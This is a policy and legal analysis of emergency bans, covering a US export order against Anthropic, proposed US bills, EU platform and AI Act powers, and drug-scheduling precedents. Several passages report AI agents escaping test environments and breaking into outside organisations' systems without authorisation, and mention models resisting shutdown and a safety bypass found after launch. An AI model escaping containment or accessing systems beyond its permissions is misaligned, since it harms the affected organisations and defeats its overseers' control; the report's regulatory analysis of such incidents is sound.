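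### Secrecy, standards and the government's defence

The public learned of the order from Anthropic. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considered this a failure of the rule of law, which requires that people can know the rules in advance and that officials treat like cases alike. Anthropic could not have foreseen that export law would apply to a chatbot, and other companies with similar models received no letter.

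Members of both parties in Congress raised similar objections. On 18 June four members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence the department had, whether it had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem, and what would lead it to lift the order. They also asked whether it had followed the 2018 act's procedure for controls on emerging technology, which involves other agencies and public notice.

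Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, defended the letter at a House hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). The press had reported that Amazon's chief executive raised the matter with the White House, but Kessler denied that a phone call had prompted the letter and said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Other departments had not reviewed the letter. Kessler said that "is informed" letters do not need the approval that the State, Defense and Energy departments give to licences. The lawmakers had asked about the procedure for emerging technology, which his answer did not address.

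There are reasonable arguments for secrecy and speed, since publishing the details of a bypass helps attackers use it and a public rulemaking would have taken far longer than fixing the flaw. Just Security adds that without a broader AI safety law, Commerce may have had no tool except a private order to one company. These arguments don't explain why Lutnick left the reason out of his letter to Anthropic. The company already knew about its model's weaknesses and could have fixed the right one sooner if the department had described it in writing.

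The government's earlier dispute with Anthropic made the silence look worse. The Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the export order as proof that he had been right to drop the company. In August a federal judge ruled that the label had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The ruling concerned a different department and measure, so it does not show that Commerce acted out of spite, but Commerce could have answered that suspicion by giving written reasons.

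### Proposals for a lawful power

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for testing powerful models. Developers may give the government access up to 30 days before release, and the order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing. Kessler told the House that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not take part, so the scheme is less voluntary than it looks.

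Anthropic does not oppose government power to block models. In an essay days before the letter arrived, Amodei argued that the government should have this power when outside assessment shows unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism. Mayer Brown suggests a modest improvement within existing law, in which the bureau could publish a control on AI models in a holding category for new technologies so that every developer would know which technical thresholds cause concern.

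In July, two of the four lawmakers who had questioned Lutnick introduced bills in the US House of Representatives. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, sponsored the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, sponsored the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

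| | Letter of 12 June | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Ground | Risk of use by foreign military intelligence | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | An incident that has already happened, such as a model resisting shutdown |
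| Time limit | None | 45 days, then 90 days, renewable on fresh findings | None |
| Company's first remedy | Apply for a licence | Chance to fix the problem, unless too urgent; then a hearing | Petition within 48 hours, with an answer within five days |
| Courts | Ordinary lawsuit | Only after the 90-day order begins, except for constitutional claims | Appeals court, within 60 days |

The FRONTIER Act would address most of the criticisms of the June letter. Each order would have to describe the danger, state what would end it and, where a fix is possible, describe the fix. At a hearing the government would have to show the company its evidence and prove its case. The Secretary could not repeat a 45-day order on the same facts, and Congress would receive a copy of every order within three days.

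An 18-day ban would fit within the first 45 days, however. During that time the Secretary would not have to publish the order, and courts could review it only on constitutional grounds. The public might get official notice only when the ban ended. This deliberately favours speed, but a company could lose its newest product for six weeks without being able to challenge the factual basis for the ban in court.

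Anthropic's main defence might also have failed under the bill. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get elsewhere, but only from "a source other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model). A company therefore could not easily defend its model by showing that a rival's provides the same information. This limit makes some sense, because developers could otherwise defeat orders by citing one another's models. Anthropic could still have argued that a few minor software flaws fall far short of the threshold of 50 casualties or a billion dollars.

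The bill would make its procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce might still restrict a model under export law by giving a different reason, such as diversion to foreign spies, the reason given in the June letter. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, finds other gaps. Only the auditors of about five of the largest developers would have to alert the Secretary to a danger. The bill also provides no money for the new office and no power to demand documents.

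The Kill Switch Act would hardly have covered the June case. It applies to models that escape control or cause great harm in ways their makers did not intend, and it excludes anything that happens during structured testing. It does not list tricking a model into giving a forbidden answer. The act would require large developers to maintain a working means of shutting their systems down, and a company that disobeyed an emergency order could face penalties of $20 million a day.

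Other proposals would move the government's check to before launch. In September Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a House bill that would make developers submit their most powerful models to the National Security Agency before release, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). An earlier Senate bill would give a similar testing role to the Department of Energy, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Such reviews would reduce but not eliminate the need for emergency bans, since researchers found the Fable 5 bypass after launch even though government testers had helped prepare the release.

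Congress has passed none of these bills. The Kill Switch Act was still in committee at the end of August, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*. Mills reported on 20 September that neither the Gottheimer bill nor the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act had reached a floor vote.

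## Provisional powers in EU platform and AI law

The US Commerce Department had to stretch export law to cover a chatbot, but the EU has two laws whose provisional powers apply to AI products more directly. The Digital Services Act covers the largest online platforms, and the AI Act covers AI systems and the models behind them. The European Commission has used the Digital Services Act to get a TikTok feature withdrawn, without issuing the order it had threatened. The AI Act's powers are four months old, and there is no public record of a ban under them.

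### What Article 70 requires

Article 70 of the Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, lets the Commission order interim measures against a platform while it investigates. The Commission must first open formal proceedings, provisionally find that the platform has broken the act, and show that the matter is urgent because users risk serious damage. The order lasts for a set period, which the Commission can renew. According to *DSA Recital 142*, the power exists to prevent developments that a final decision could hardly reverse.

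The Article 70 power covers only services on the Commission's list of very large platforms and search engines, which must have about 45 million active users in the EU. DeepSeek's app had 16 million downloads worldwide after 18 days, so an app can alarm several governments long before Article 70 applies. The power is more useful against a new feature on a platform that is already listed, such as Grok's image editing on X.

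The threatened damage must also be to "recipients of the service", meaning its users. A woman whose photograph Grok altered may never have used X. The Commission could point to victims who did use it, but the wording is better suited to features that harm their users than to features that harm other people.

### TikTok Lite

In spring 2024 TikTok launched a separate app, TikTok Lite, in France and Spain. Adult users could earn points by watching videos, liking posts, following creators and inviting friends, and exchange the points for Amazon vouchers, gift cards or coins for tipping creators. The Commission feared that the rewards would encourage addiction. It worried most about children, because it suspected that TikTok had no effective age checks.

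A listed platform must send the Commission a risk assessment before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on its risks. On 17 April the Commission gave TikTok 24 hours to submit this document, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission opens proceedings against TikTok*. TikTok missed the deadline.

The Commission opened formal proceedings on 22 April. According to its press release, reprinted in CDE Almería's *European Commission initiates second formal procedure against TikTok* (2024), the Commission set a new deadline of 23 April for the document, with fines for missing it. It also announced that it intended to suspend the rewards throughout the EU until it had assessed their safety. TikTok had until 24 April to argue against the suspension.

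TikTok submitted the assessment on 23 April, according to Euronews' *TikTok suspends rewards in Lite app in the wake of EU probe* (2024). The next afternoon, it announced that it was voluntarily suspending the rewards, an hour and a half before its defence was due, according to Table.Media's *DSA* (2024). New users lost access to the rewards that day, and existing users were to lose it by 1 May. The suspension was initially for 60 days, and TikTok also paused the launch in other EU countries, according to the Commission's statement, reprinted by IEU Monitoring (2024).

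On 5 August the Commission made legally binding TikTok's promises to withdraw the rewards from the EU permanently and not to launch another programme to get round the withdrawal (European Commission, *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU*, 2024). Breaking either promise would itself breach the Digital Services Act. The case was the first the Commission closed under the act, and it took 105 days.

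### What the threat achieved without an order

The threat worked about as fast as an order could have. TikTok stopped the rewards seven days after the Commission's first request and two days after the threat. The timing was probably not a coincidence, since TikTok had let the first deadline pass and gave way only when its defence was nearly due. The suspension amounted to an interim ban agreed under pressure, and the August decision made it permanent.

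The Commission's case against TikTok was unusually easy because it did not have to prove that the rewards were addictive. TikTok had launched them without first filing the required document, and filing it late did not remedy the breach. The Commission is examining a similar failure in its case against X over Grok, so a provisional finding there could rest on the same kind of evidence.

TikTok also had little to lose by dropping the rewards. They were a few weeks old and existed in two countries, and TikTok could remove them without changing its main app. A company would have much more reason to fight the suspension of its main product.

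Settling early had drawbacks for the Commission. The initial 60-day suspension ran out on 23 June, six weeks before TikTok's promises became binding. During that gap, the Commission could rely only on the open case and its earlier threat to keep the suspension in place. The case also ended without a ruling on whether TikTok had broken the act. No court reviewed how much evidence the Commission needs for a provisional finding, or whether a risk to mental health counts as serious damage, so the next company that receives such a threat can still contest both.

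### The AI Act's national procedure

The AI Act gives national authorities a provisional power in Article 79, which covers AI systems of any size. It has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*. The text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 79* sets out these steps:

1. An authority that has sufficient reason to think an AI system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights evaluates whether the system complies with the act. This has no deadline.
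2. If the authority finds a breach, it orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system. The authority sets the deadline, which can be at most 15 working days.
3. If the company does not do enough in that time, the authority restricts or bans the system on its national market, or has it withdrawn or recalled.
4. The authority notifies the Commission and the other EU countries, giving details of the breach, the length of the measure and the company's arguments.
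5. If nobody objects within three months, the measure counts as justified. For practices that the act prohibits outright, the period is 30 days.

The ban therefore starts at the third step, and the three months affect only what happens elsewhere in the EU. Once a measure counts as justified, the other countries must restrict the system too. If another country or the Commission objects, the Commission consults the authority and the company and evaluates the measure, according to Springlex's *Article 81 Union safeguard procedure*. The Commission has six months from the notification to decide, or 60 days for a prohibited practice.

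Under Article 79, the authority must complete an evaluation and give the company a chance to fix the problem before it can restrict a system. This is more cautious than the data protection power that Italy used to restrict ChatGPT before negotiating any corrections. It protects companies from a mistaken ban, but a system can go on doing harm during the evaluation.

In July 2026 the EU changed who may use the procedure by amending the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, published as the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Since 2 August, the Commission's AI Office has had exclusive authority over some AI systems, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. These are mainly systems, such as ChatGPT, whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model. For them the AI Office has all the powers of a national authority,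 including those in Article 79. It can fine a company up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day that it ignores an order to correct a system, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

A national authority worried about such a chatbot can ask the AI Office to act, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. Having a single regulator avoids disputes over jurisdiction like the one that undid Italy's fine against OpenAI, but the country where a problem first appears can no longer use the AI Act to stop the chatbot on its own. Its data protection authority keeps its separate powers.

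### Powers over general-purpose models

The Commission also supervises the models themselves and has been able to enforce the rules for them since 2 August 2026. Makers of the most advanced models must deal with large-scale risks such as cyberattacks, loss of control and help with biological weapons, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Models on the market before August 2025 are exempt from enforcement until August 2027.

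*Article 92* of the AI Act (AI Act Service Desk) lets the AI Office evaluate a model and demand access to it, including its source code. This could end long negotiations over access. Anthropic, for example, agreed in June to share its Mythos model only after months of EU requests, The Next Web reported. Elisabetta Righini, a Sidley Austin lawyer quoted in that report, points out that the Commission can fine a company just for blocking an evaluation.

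Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, the Commission can request three kinds of measure where necessary and appropriate:

- steps to comply with the act
- steps to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised serious concern about harm across the EU
- restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model

The AI Office can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company, and the Commission can make any promises the company gives there binding, much as it did with TikTok. A company that refuses a "request" still risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

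Article 93 does not mention urgency, but the European Commission's own procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), contain an explicit emergency power. They took effect on 10 August. Their Article 5(3) lets the Commission order interim measures against a model's provider before opening proceedings, including keeping the model off the market. These measures require a provisional finding of a breach and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects.

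The power is broader than Article 70 of the Digital Services Act. The Commission can use it before opening a case and against a company of any size, the people at risk need not be users, and the rules set no time limit. But the wording oddly mentions only the period before proceedings begin. A company could therefore argue that the Commission loses the power once it opens a case, which is when Article 70 begins to apply.

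The legal basis is also open to challenge. Parliament and the member states wrote the interim power into the Digital Services Act. In the AI Act, they gave the Commission the power to request measures and told it to write detailed procedures for evaluations and fines. The first company to receive an emergency order will probably argue that the power to pull a model off the market is more than a procedural detail. The Commission's best reply is that Article 93 already lets it ask for a model's withdrawal and that the new rules only set out how it does so in an emergency. EU judges have also recognised interim powers in competition law before legislators wrote them down.

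The clause was already in the draft that the Commission published in March (PPC Land, *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*, 2026), so companies had notice of it. The final version gives companies at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings before a fine, up from 14 in the draft. That period does not apply to interim orders. For those, companies have the AI Act's general right to a hearing unless the matter is too urgent.

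### How long each route takes

The table shows elapsed calendar days, assuming the authority gives the company the normal minimum of ten working days to be heard and then uses every deadline in full. Day 0 is the day the authority first contacts the company or, in the fourth row, the day a national authority writes to the AI Office.

| Route | Product restricted | Restriction settled |
|---|---|---|
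| Digital Services Act, at the pace of the TikTok Lite case | Day 7 | Day 110, by binding promises |
| AI Act Article 79, ordinary breach | Day 35, in one country | About day 127, or day 218 after an objection |
| AI Act Article 79, prohibited practice | Day 35, in one country | Day 65, or day 95 after an objection |
| AI Office, at a national authority's request | About day 157 | No deadline |
| Interim order against a general-purpose model | No minimum | No deadline |

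The Article 79 rows leave out the evaluation, so the real times would be longer. Grok produced most of its sexualised images within 11 days. On this schedule, every AI Act route with a deadline would have restricted it only after those 11 days.

Under Article 79 of the AI Act, an authority can skip the hearing if the matter is urgent, and it can give a company one day instead of 15 to correct a fault. It could then impose a national ban within days of finishing its evaluation. The evaluation itself is harder to shorten, because the authority has to check the system against all the act's requirements and may need technical staff and access that it lacks.

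### The inquiries into escaped AI agents

The first serious test of the new powers over models concerns AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems during testing. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during tests and accessed the systems of three outside organisations without authorisation.

Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026, citing Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). On 9 October the Commission called a special meeting of its scientific advisers to discuss loss of control over models (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told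 them that the first requests had gone to the makers of the most advanced models around the world. The questions covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models, and included whether companies test models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson, however, said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Officials also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisations in the EU.

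Lawyers doubt that the AI Act covers the incidents. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

The Commission can argue that the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and that an agent that breaks into a real company has left the laboratory. But the act uses that phrase for tests that a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory, so it fits an accidental escape poorly. The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires makers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its sale. The duty to address development risks would mean little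 if the act covered nothing before release. The companies can answer that Article 55 applies only once a model is on the market, so much may depend on whether the escaped models, or closely related ones, were already on sale.

If the exclusion applies, there is no breach on which to base a provisional finding. Even if it does not, an interim ban that kept a model off the European market would not stop its maker from testing it in California, and the testing was the dangerous part. An order to secure the test environments would address that danger better, and the wording of Article 5(3) seems broad enough to allow one.

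The Commission has not ordered any provisional measures, although it could have done so from 10 August without opening a case. That is defensible, since both companies were cooperating and the known break-ins were over. An order would also have had political consequences. After Brussels fined Google $1 billion in a separate case in July, President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs, according to The Next Web.

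### The ban on "nudification" tools

The EU's lasting response to the Grok images was a ban that has applied since 2 December 2026. It forbids the sale, supply or use in the EU of AI systems that generate sexually explicit or intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. National authorities and the AI Office enforce it, and individuals can complain to them or go straight to court. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

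The permanent ban took effect 336 days after the surge on X began, too late to stop a burst that lasted less than two weeks. Lawmakers moved quickly by their own standards because they could add the ban to the Digital Omnibus, which the Commission had proposed in November 2025 for other reasons. Parliament and the member states agreed on the text in May 2026, approved it in June, and gave companies until December to comply. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) notes that the December date was specific to the new prohibitions.

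A flat prohibition on nudification apps can make the next interim ban faster. An authority no longer has to build a case from missing risk reports or privacy notices, because offering the app is itself the breach. The other EU countries then have 30 days to object instead of three months. The company also has less to negotiate about, since an app made only to undress people cannot comply by adding a notice or a form.

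Many such apps come from operators that a European authority can barely reach, as Italy found with Clothoff. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission therefore used the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, through which people find the apps, how they keep nudification apps off their services. All four are large, have offices in Europe and can remove an app without its maker's help.

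The prohibition will be harder to apply to general image generators that can also digitally undress people, as Grok did. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the prohibition and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, so for now authorities have to enforce it without final guidance.

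## Temporary bans on drugs and medicines

The EU has not yet used its provisional powers over AI models to impose a ban, but drug authorities have been issuing temporary bans for forty years, so most of those bans have had time to end. Authorities use two mechanisms. Temporary control puts a new recreational drug under criminal law while officials gather evidence. A suspension stops the use of a licensed medicine or vaccine, usually after reports of a rare side effect. Temporary controls almost always become permanent, while suspensions more often end with the product back in use under a new warning.

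### Temporary control in the United States

The US Controlled Substances Act sorts drugs into five schedules. Schedule I, the strictest, includes heroin, and people may handle Schedule I drugs only for federally approved research. To add a drug to a schedule permanently, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) must weigh eight factors and obtain a scientific evaluation from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). If HHS recommends against control, the DEA cannot schedule the drug.

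In 1984 Congress created a shortcut, which the Congressional Research Service's *Temporary Control of 7-Hydroxymitragynine (7-OH) and Related Substances* (2026) describes:

1. The DEA notifies HHS and publishes a notice of intent at least 30 days before it acts.
2. It must find that control is "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety".
3. Its order puts the drug in Schedule I for up to two years.
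4. If the DEA has started permanent proceedings by then, it can extend the order for up to one more year.

For the hazard finding, the DEA considers only three of the eight factors: how people abuse the drug, how widely, and what risk it poses to public health. It does not have to consider whether the drug has an accepted medical use (DEA, *Schedules of Controlled Substances*, 2026), and HHS's view does not bind it. The DEA cannot issue a temporary order for drugs that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved or is letting researchers test on patients. Courts cannot review a temporary order directly, although they can review a permanent one.

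This emergency route is slow compared with AI bans. On 15 December 2025 the DEA wrote to HHS that it wanted to control three opioids related to kratom, a plant sold in American shops. It published its notice on 6 July 2026 and its order on 26 August, 254 days after the letter. Indonesia, by contrast, blocked Grok ten days after the surge in misuse began. The 30 days' notice accounts for little of the difference, because most of the time went on earlier steps, including an exchange of letters with HHS and the DEA's analysis of the three factors.

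### What became of 110 temporary controls

DEA's *Scheduling Actions* (2025) lists the agency's scheduling decisions from 1971 to 17 November 2025 and marks each temporary placement with an asterisk, so a reader can trace each drug to its next entry. It contains 132 temporary placements, excluding extensions and counting the class of "fentanyl-related substances" as one. Of these, 22 date from 2023 or later and had not yet reached the three-year limit. The table shows what happened to the other 110.

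| Ending | Placements |
|---|---|
| Made permanent by the DEA, according to the list | 96 |
| Made permanent by Congress | 8 |
| Made permanent, though the list has no later entry | 3 |
| Lapsed | 2 |
| Withdrawn | 1 |

In a 2012 law, Congress made seven placements from 2011 permanent, covering five synthetic cannabinoids (laboratory-made drugs that act like cannabis) and two stimulants. The eighth placement Congress made permanent was the fentanyl class. The three placements without a later entry are hallucinogens known as NBOMes, which federal regulations now list permanently in Schedule I. Of the 110 placements, 107 (97 per cent) became permanent.

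The two that lapsed were benzylfentanyl and thenylfentanyl, whose temporary control ended in November 1986. Officials found that neither had any potential for abuse. In 2020, benzylfentanyl was placed under a different kind of control because drug makers can use it to make fentanyl. The DEA withdrew its control of TFMPP, a stimulant-like drug, in March 2004, shortly before the temporary order expired.

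The 97 per cent figure shows that, for a drug maker or user, a temporary order has in practice been the start of a permanent ban. It does not measure how often the DEA was right, because the DEA both issues the temporary order and proposes the permanent one, and it tends to pick close chemical relatives of drugs that are already illegal. The figure also leaves out notices that the DEA dropped before they became orders, such as its 2016 notice on kratom.

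The time limit on a temporary ban doesn't seem to make the DEA reconsider the ban, but it does make the agency finish the paperwork for a permanent one. The DEA put ten synthetic stimulants under temporary control on 7 March 2014, extended the order for a year, and made it permanent on 1 March 2017, six days before the limit. It made control of five cannabinoids permanent in April 2022, nine days before the limit. It missed the limit in one early case, when its temporary control of beta-hydroxy-3-methylfentanyl, a relative of fentanyl, lapsed on 29 May 1987, 224 days before the permanent listing.

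The DEA is also keeping its more recent temporary bans in place. It has made its 2023 controls on five sedatives permanent. In December 2025 it extended its control of several cannabinoids, including CUMYL-PEGACLONE, whose order runs to 12 December 2026 (DEA, 2025).

### MDMA and who may sign the order

MDMA, better known as ecstasy, was among the first drugs to come under temporary control. Some American psychotherapists were using it with patients in the early 1980s. The DEA proposed an ordinary ban in July 1984, and the therapists opposed it. While those proceedings continued, the agency issued an emergency order that took effect on 1 July 1985. It extended the order after a year and made the ban permanent on 13 November 1986.

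Defendants in criminal cases then challenged the emergency order. Congress had given the power to issue such orders to the attorney general, who had not formally delegated it to the DEA when the agency used it. Two federal appeals courts held the MDMA order invalid for that reason, in *United States v. Spain* (1987) and *United States v. Emerson* (1988). In *United States v. Caudle* (1987), a third court faulted the DEA for publishing a notice in May 1985 but not the separate order that the law required. Defendants charged under the temporary order could therefore escape conviction in those courts.

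The Supreme Court settled the question in *Touby v. United States* (1991), which concerned a stimulant that the DEA had put under temporary control in 1987. By then the attorney general had delegated the power properly, and the court upheld the arrangement. It also held that someone facing trial may challenge a temporary order as a defence. The bar on judicial review therefore stops a manufacturer from suing in advance but not a defendant from contesting the order, so somebody has to risk prison to test it.

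The permanent ban on MDMA also lost in court. In *Grinspoon v. DEA* (1987), an appeals court rejected the agency's view that a drug has no accepted medical use simply because the FDA has not approved it. The DEA took MDMA off the schedules on 27 January 1988 and put it back on 23 March with new reasons. The US government similarly reissued its 2010 drilling moratorium after a court had blocked it. In both cases, the challengers won on the agency's reasoning or procedure but still faced a ban afterwards.

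### Kratom and 7-OH

Kratom is a Southeast Asian tree related to the coffee plant. Its leaves act as a stimulant in small doses and a sedative in larger ones, and many Americans buy it in smoke shops, at petrol stations and online. On 31 August 2016, the DEA gave notice that it would put the plant's two main active compounds, mitragynine and 7-hydroxymitragynine (7-OH), under temporary control, which would have made kratom itself illegal. After receiving a large number of comments, the agency cancelled the plan in its *Withdrawal of Notice of Intent to Temporarily Place Mitragynine and 7-Hydroxymitragynine* (2016), published on 13 October.

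The kratom case shows how much the 30 days' notice can matter. Kratom had many users, who were breaking no federal drug law and had an organised industry behind them, whereas most new synthetic drugs have nobody willing to defend them in public.

Ten years later the DEA tried again with a narrower target. Kratom leaves contain only traces of 7-OH, but manufacturers can make it from mitragynine and sell it in concentrated tablets, gummies and drinks. According to the National Institute on Drug Abuse, a federal research body, 7-OH can cause the slowed breathing that makes opioid overdoses fatal, an effect researchers have not found with kratom leaves. On 1 July 2026, DEA (2026) announced that it would control 7-OH above a set concentration, together with three related opioids called MGPI, MGM-15 and MGM-16.

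The DEA could have issued both orders as early as 5 August. It controlled the three relatives on 26 August but did not control 7-OH then, the only one of the four already known to occur naturally in kratom. Its first plan had set the limit at 0.05 per cent, or 1 milligram in a processed item such as a pill. In *Temporary Placement of 7-Hydroxymitragynine Above a Specified Threshold in Schedule I* (2026), HHS asked the public to comment on that threshold and then gave people more time to respond.

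The order on the three relatives had no threshold. In August the American Kratom Association, an industry group, sued to stop it from covering ordinary kratom that contains traces of MGPI. HHS then found evidence that some kratom products may contain such traces. On 9 October the Justice Department announced new notices with a threshold for both 7-OH and MGPI (Diaz, 2026, *DEA Reevaluates Regulations on 7-OH and Other Kratom-Linked Opioids*).

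The DEA eventually issued the 7-OH order. It filed the order on 4 December, to take effect on 9 December 2026 and last two years, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Schedules Dec. 9 Effective Date* (2026). The order covers products with more than 1 milligram of 7-OH, MGPI or both per gram or per millilitre. It also covers products with less than 100 times as much mitragynine as those two compounds, which is meant to catch enriched products. Kratom leaf with natural traces of these compounds stays legal under federal drug law.

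HHS had recommended control of some 7-OH products in July 2025, about sixteen months before the order, and reported exposures rose during the delay. According to Diaz, American poison centres received 593 reports of exposure to 7-OH in the whole of 2025 and 901 in the first half of 2026, and the monthly average had doubled since the second half of 2025. Some of the increase may come from greater awareness of the drug after the FDA's warnings. The FDA had also received 169 reports of harm since 2023, of which 21 involved a death, though 7-OH was not necessarily the only cause.

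But the extra five months since July also produced a better order. If the DEA had gone ahead in August with its first thresholds, it would probably have had to defend them against the industry that forced it to retreat in 2016. An AI authority faces a similar choice when a product has a dangerous function but many people use it for other things. It can act sooner against the whole product or take longer to define the dangerous part.

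### Fentanyl and the limits of banning one drug at a time

Fentanyl is a powerful opioid that doctors use for severe pain. Chemists can slightly change its molecule to make analogues, new drugs that have similar effects but do not appear on the schedules. Between July 2015 and 1 February 2018, the DEA put 17 fentanyl analogues under temporary control one after another. Prosecutors could also charge dealers under a 1986 law on unlisted analogues, but they had to prove the chemical similarity to a new jury each time, and the results were inconsistent.

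On 6 February 2018 the DEA changed its approach and temporarily controlled every unlisted substance that differs from fentanyl in one or more of five specified ways. The order covered thousands of chemicals, most of which nobody had tested or sold.

The DEA could temporarily ban fentanyl-related substances as a class, but it could not make the ban permanent. A permanent ban requires findings about each substance's effects, potential for abuse and medical usefulness, and these are unknown for most of the class. By September 2025 the agency had permanently listed 31 of the substances individually. Congress kept the class-wide ban in force by extending the temporary order, which it had done ten times by June 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* (2025). In July 2025 the HALT Fentanyl Act made the class-wide ban permanent,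 more than seven years after the DEA issued its original two-year order.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined police and laboratory encounters with fentanyl analogues from 2016 to 2019 in *Synthetic Opioids* (2021). It found fewer encounters with analogues that the DEA had not listed individually, the group the class ban targeted. GAO did not determine the cause, but law enforcement officials credited the ban with removing the incentive to invent new versions.

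There are at least two other explanations. China, a major source of these drugs, imposed its own class-wide control in May 2019. Traffickers were also selling far more ordinary fentanyl, which was already illegal to sell. Federal courts sentenced 895 people for trafficking fentanyl in the 2019 fiscal year and 3,639 in 2024. Sentences for trafficking its analogues rose from 126 to 348 over the same period, but most of those cases probably involved analogues that the DEA had listed individually. The class order led to only two sentences in 2019 and one in 2020. So few sentences could mean that the order deterred people completely or that the market had moved on for other reasons.

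The class ban also has drawbacks that a ban on a single tested drug does not. Critics told GAO that people could go to prison over substances that turn out to be harmless, or over trace amounts, and that the ban could worsen racial disparities in sentencing. The DEA had approved all 28 researchers who applied to study the class, but scientists still complained about how long it took to get permission.

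### New drugs for old

A federal researcher and a US attorney, among others, have compared the pursuit of new fentanyl analogues to whack-a-mole. The DEA's list shows the same pattern with synthetic cannabinoids. The agency put 39 of them under temporary control in ten orders between 2011 and 2023, and many of the later drugs were slight variations on the earlier ones.

The class approach stopped this cycle for fentanyl, at least on paper. The DEA has not issued a separate temporary order for a fentanyl analogue since February 2018. But new opioids with different chemical structures then took their place on the list. From August 2020 to October 2025 the DEA temporarily controlled 19 nitazenes, a family of opioids that falls outside the fentanyl definition. In March 2021 it added brorphine, from another family, and in August 2026 it controlled four more opioids with related structures. The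 list shows what the DEA controlled, not what people took, so it cannot prove that the fentanyl ban caused the move to nitazenes, though the ban did give chemists who wanted to sell a legal opioid an obvious reason to look outside the fentanyl family.

In the kratom case, the DEA also tried to control MGM-16, a potential substitute for MGM-15. It had no evidence that anyone was selling MGM-16 to consumers, but it had found a vendor's website that listed the drug for future sale. It argued that controlling MGM-15 alone would create a loophole that manufacturers were "already poised to exploit". Extending the emergency power this way is reasonable when the substitute is nearly identical and a seller has already advertised it. The argument is much weaker for banning thousands of chemicals that nobody has made.

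Regulators of AI face the same choice between naming a product and describing what it does. An order against Clothoff leaves every other undressing app untouched. The EU's nudification ban covers any system that makes such images without consent, so it resembles the fentanyl class ban. Unlike a chemical definition, it describes the harmful use itself, so a developer cannot avoid it by rewriting the code.

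### Temporary class drug orders in the United Kingdom

Britain created a similar power in 2011. After consulting the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, a body of independent experts, the home secretary can put a new drug under a temporary class drug order for up to 12 months. The council then assesses the drug and advises whether to control it permanently. While the order is in force, making or supplying the drug is a crime, but possessing a small amount for personal use is not, although the police can confiscate it. A mistaken order therefore harms mainly sellers, whereas in the United States users can also be prosecuted under a temporary order.

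The first order, in April 2012, covered methoxetamine, a drug similar to the anaesthetic ketamine. Parliament made its control permanent in 2013. That year the government also added the NBOMe hallucinogens and a group of stimulants called benzofurans, and Parliament made their control permanent in 2014. In 2015 the government added drugs resembling methylphenidate, the active ingredient of Ritalin, and a stimulant called methiopropamine. Parliament made their control permanent in 2017.

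Britain therefore made its temporary bans permanent for all five drug groups they covered from 2012 to 2017. The sample is small, but it matches the American result even though independent experts advise on the British decisions. The last two groups needed further 12-month orders because the council wanted more evidence. The government has needed temporary bans less since the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 made it illegal to supply almost any new drug that affects the mind.

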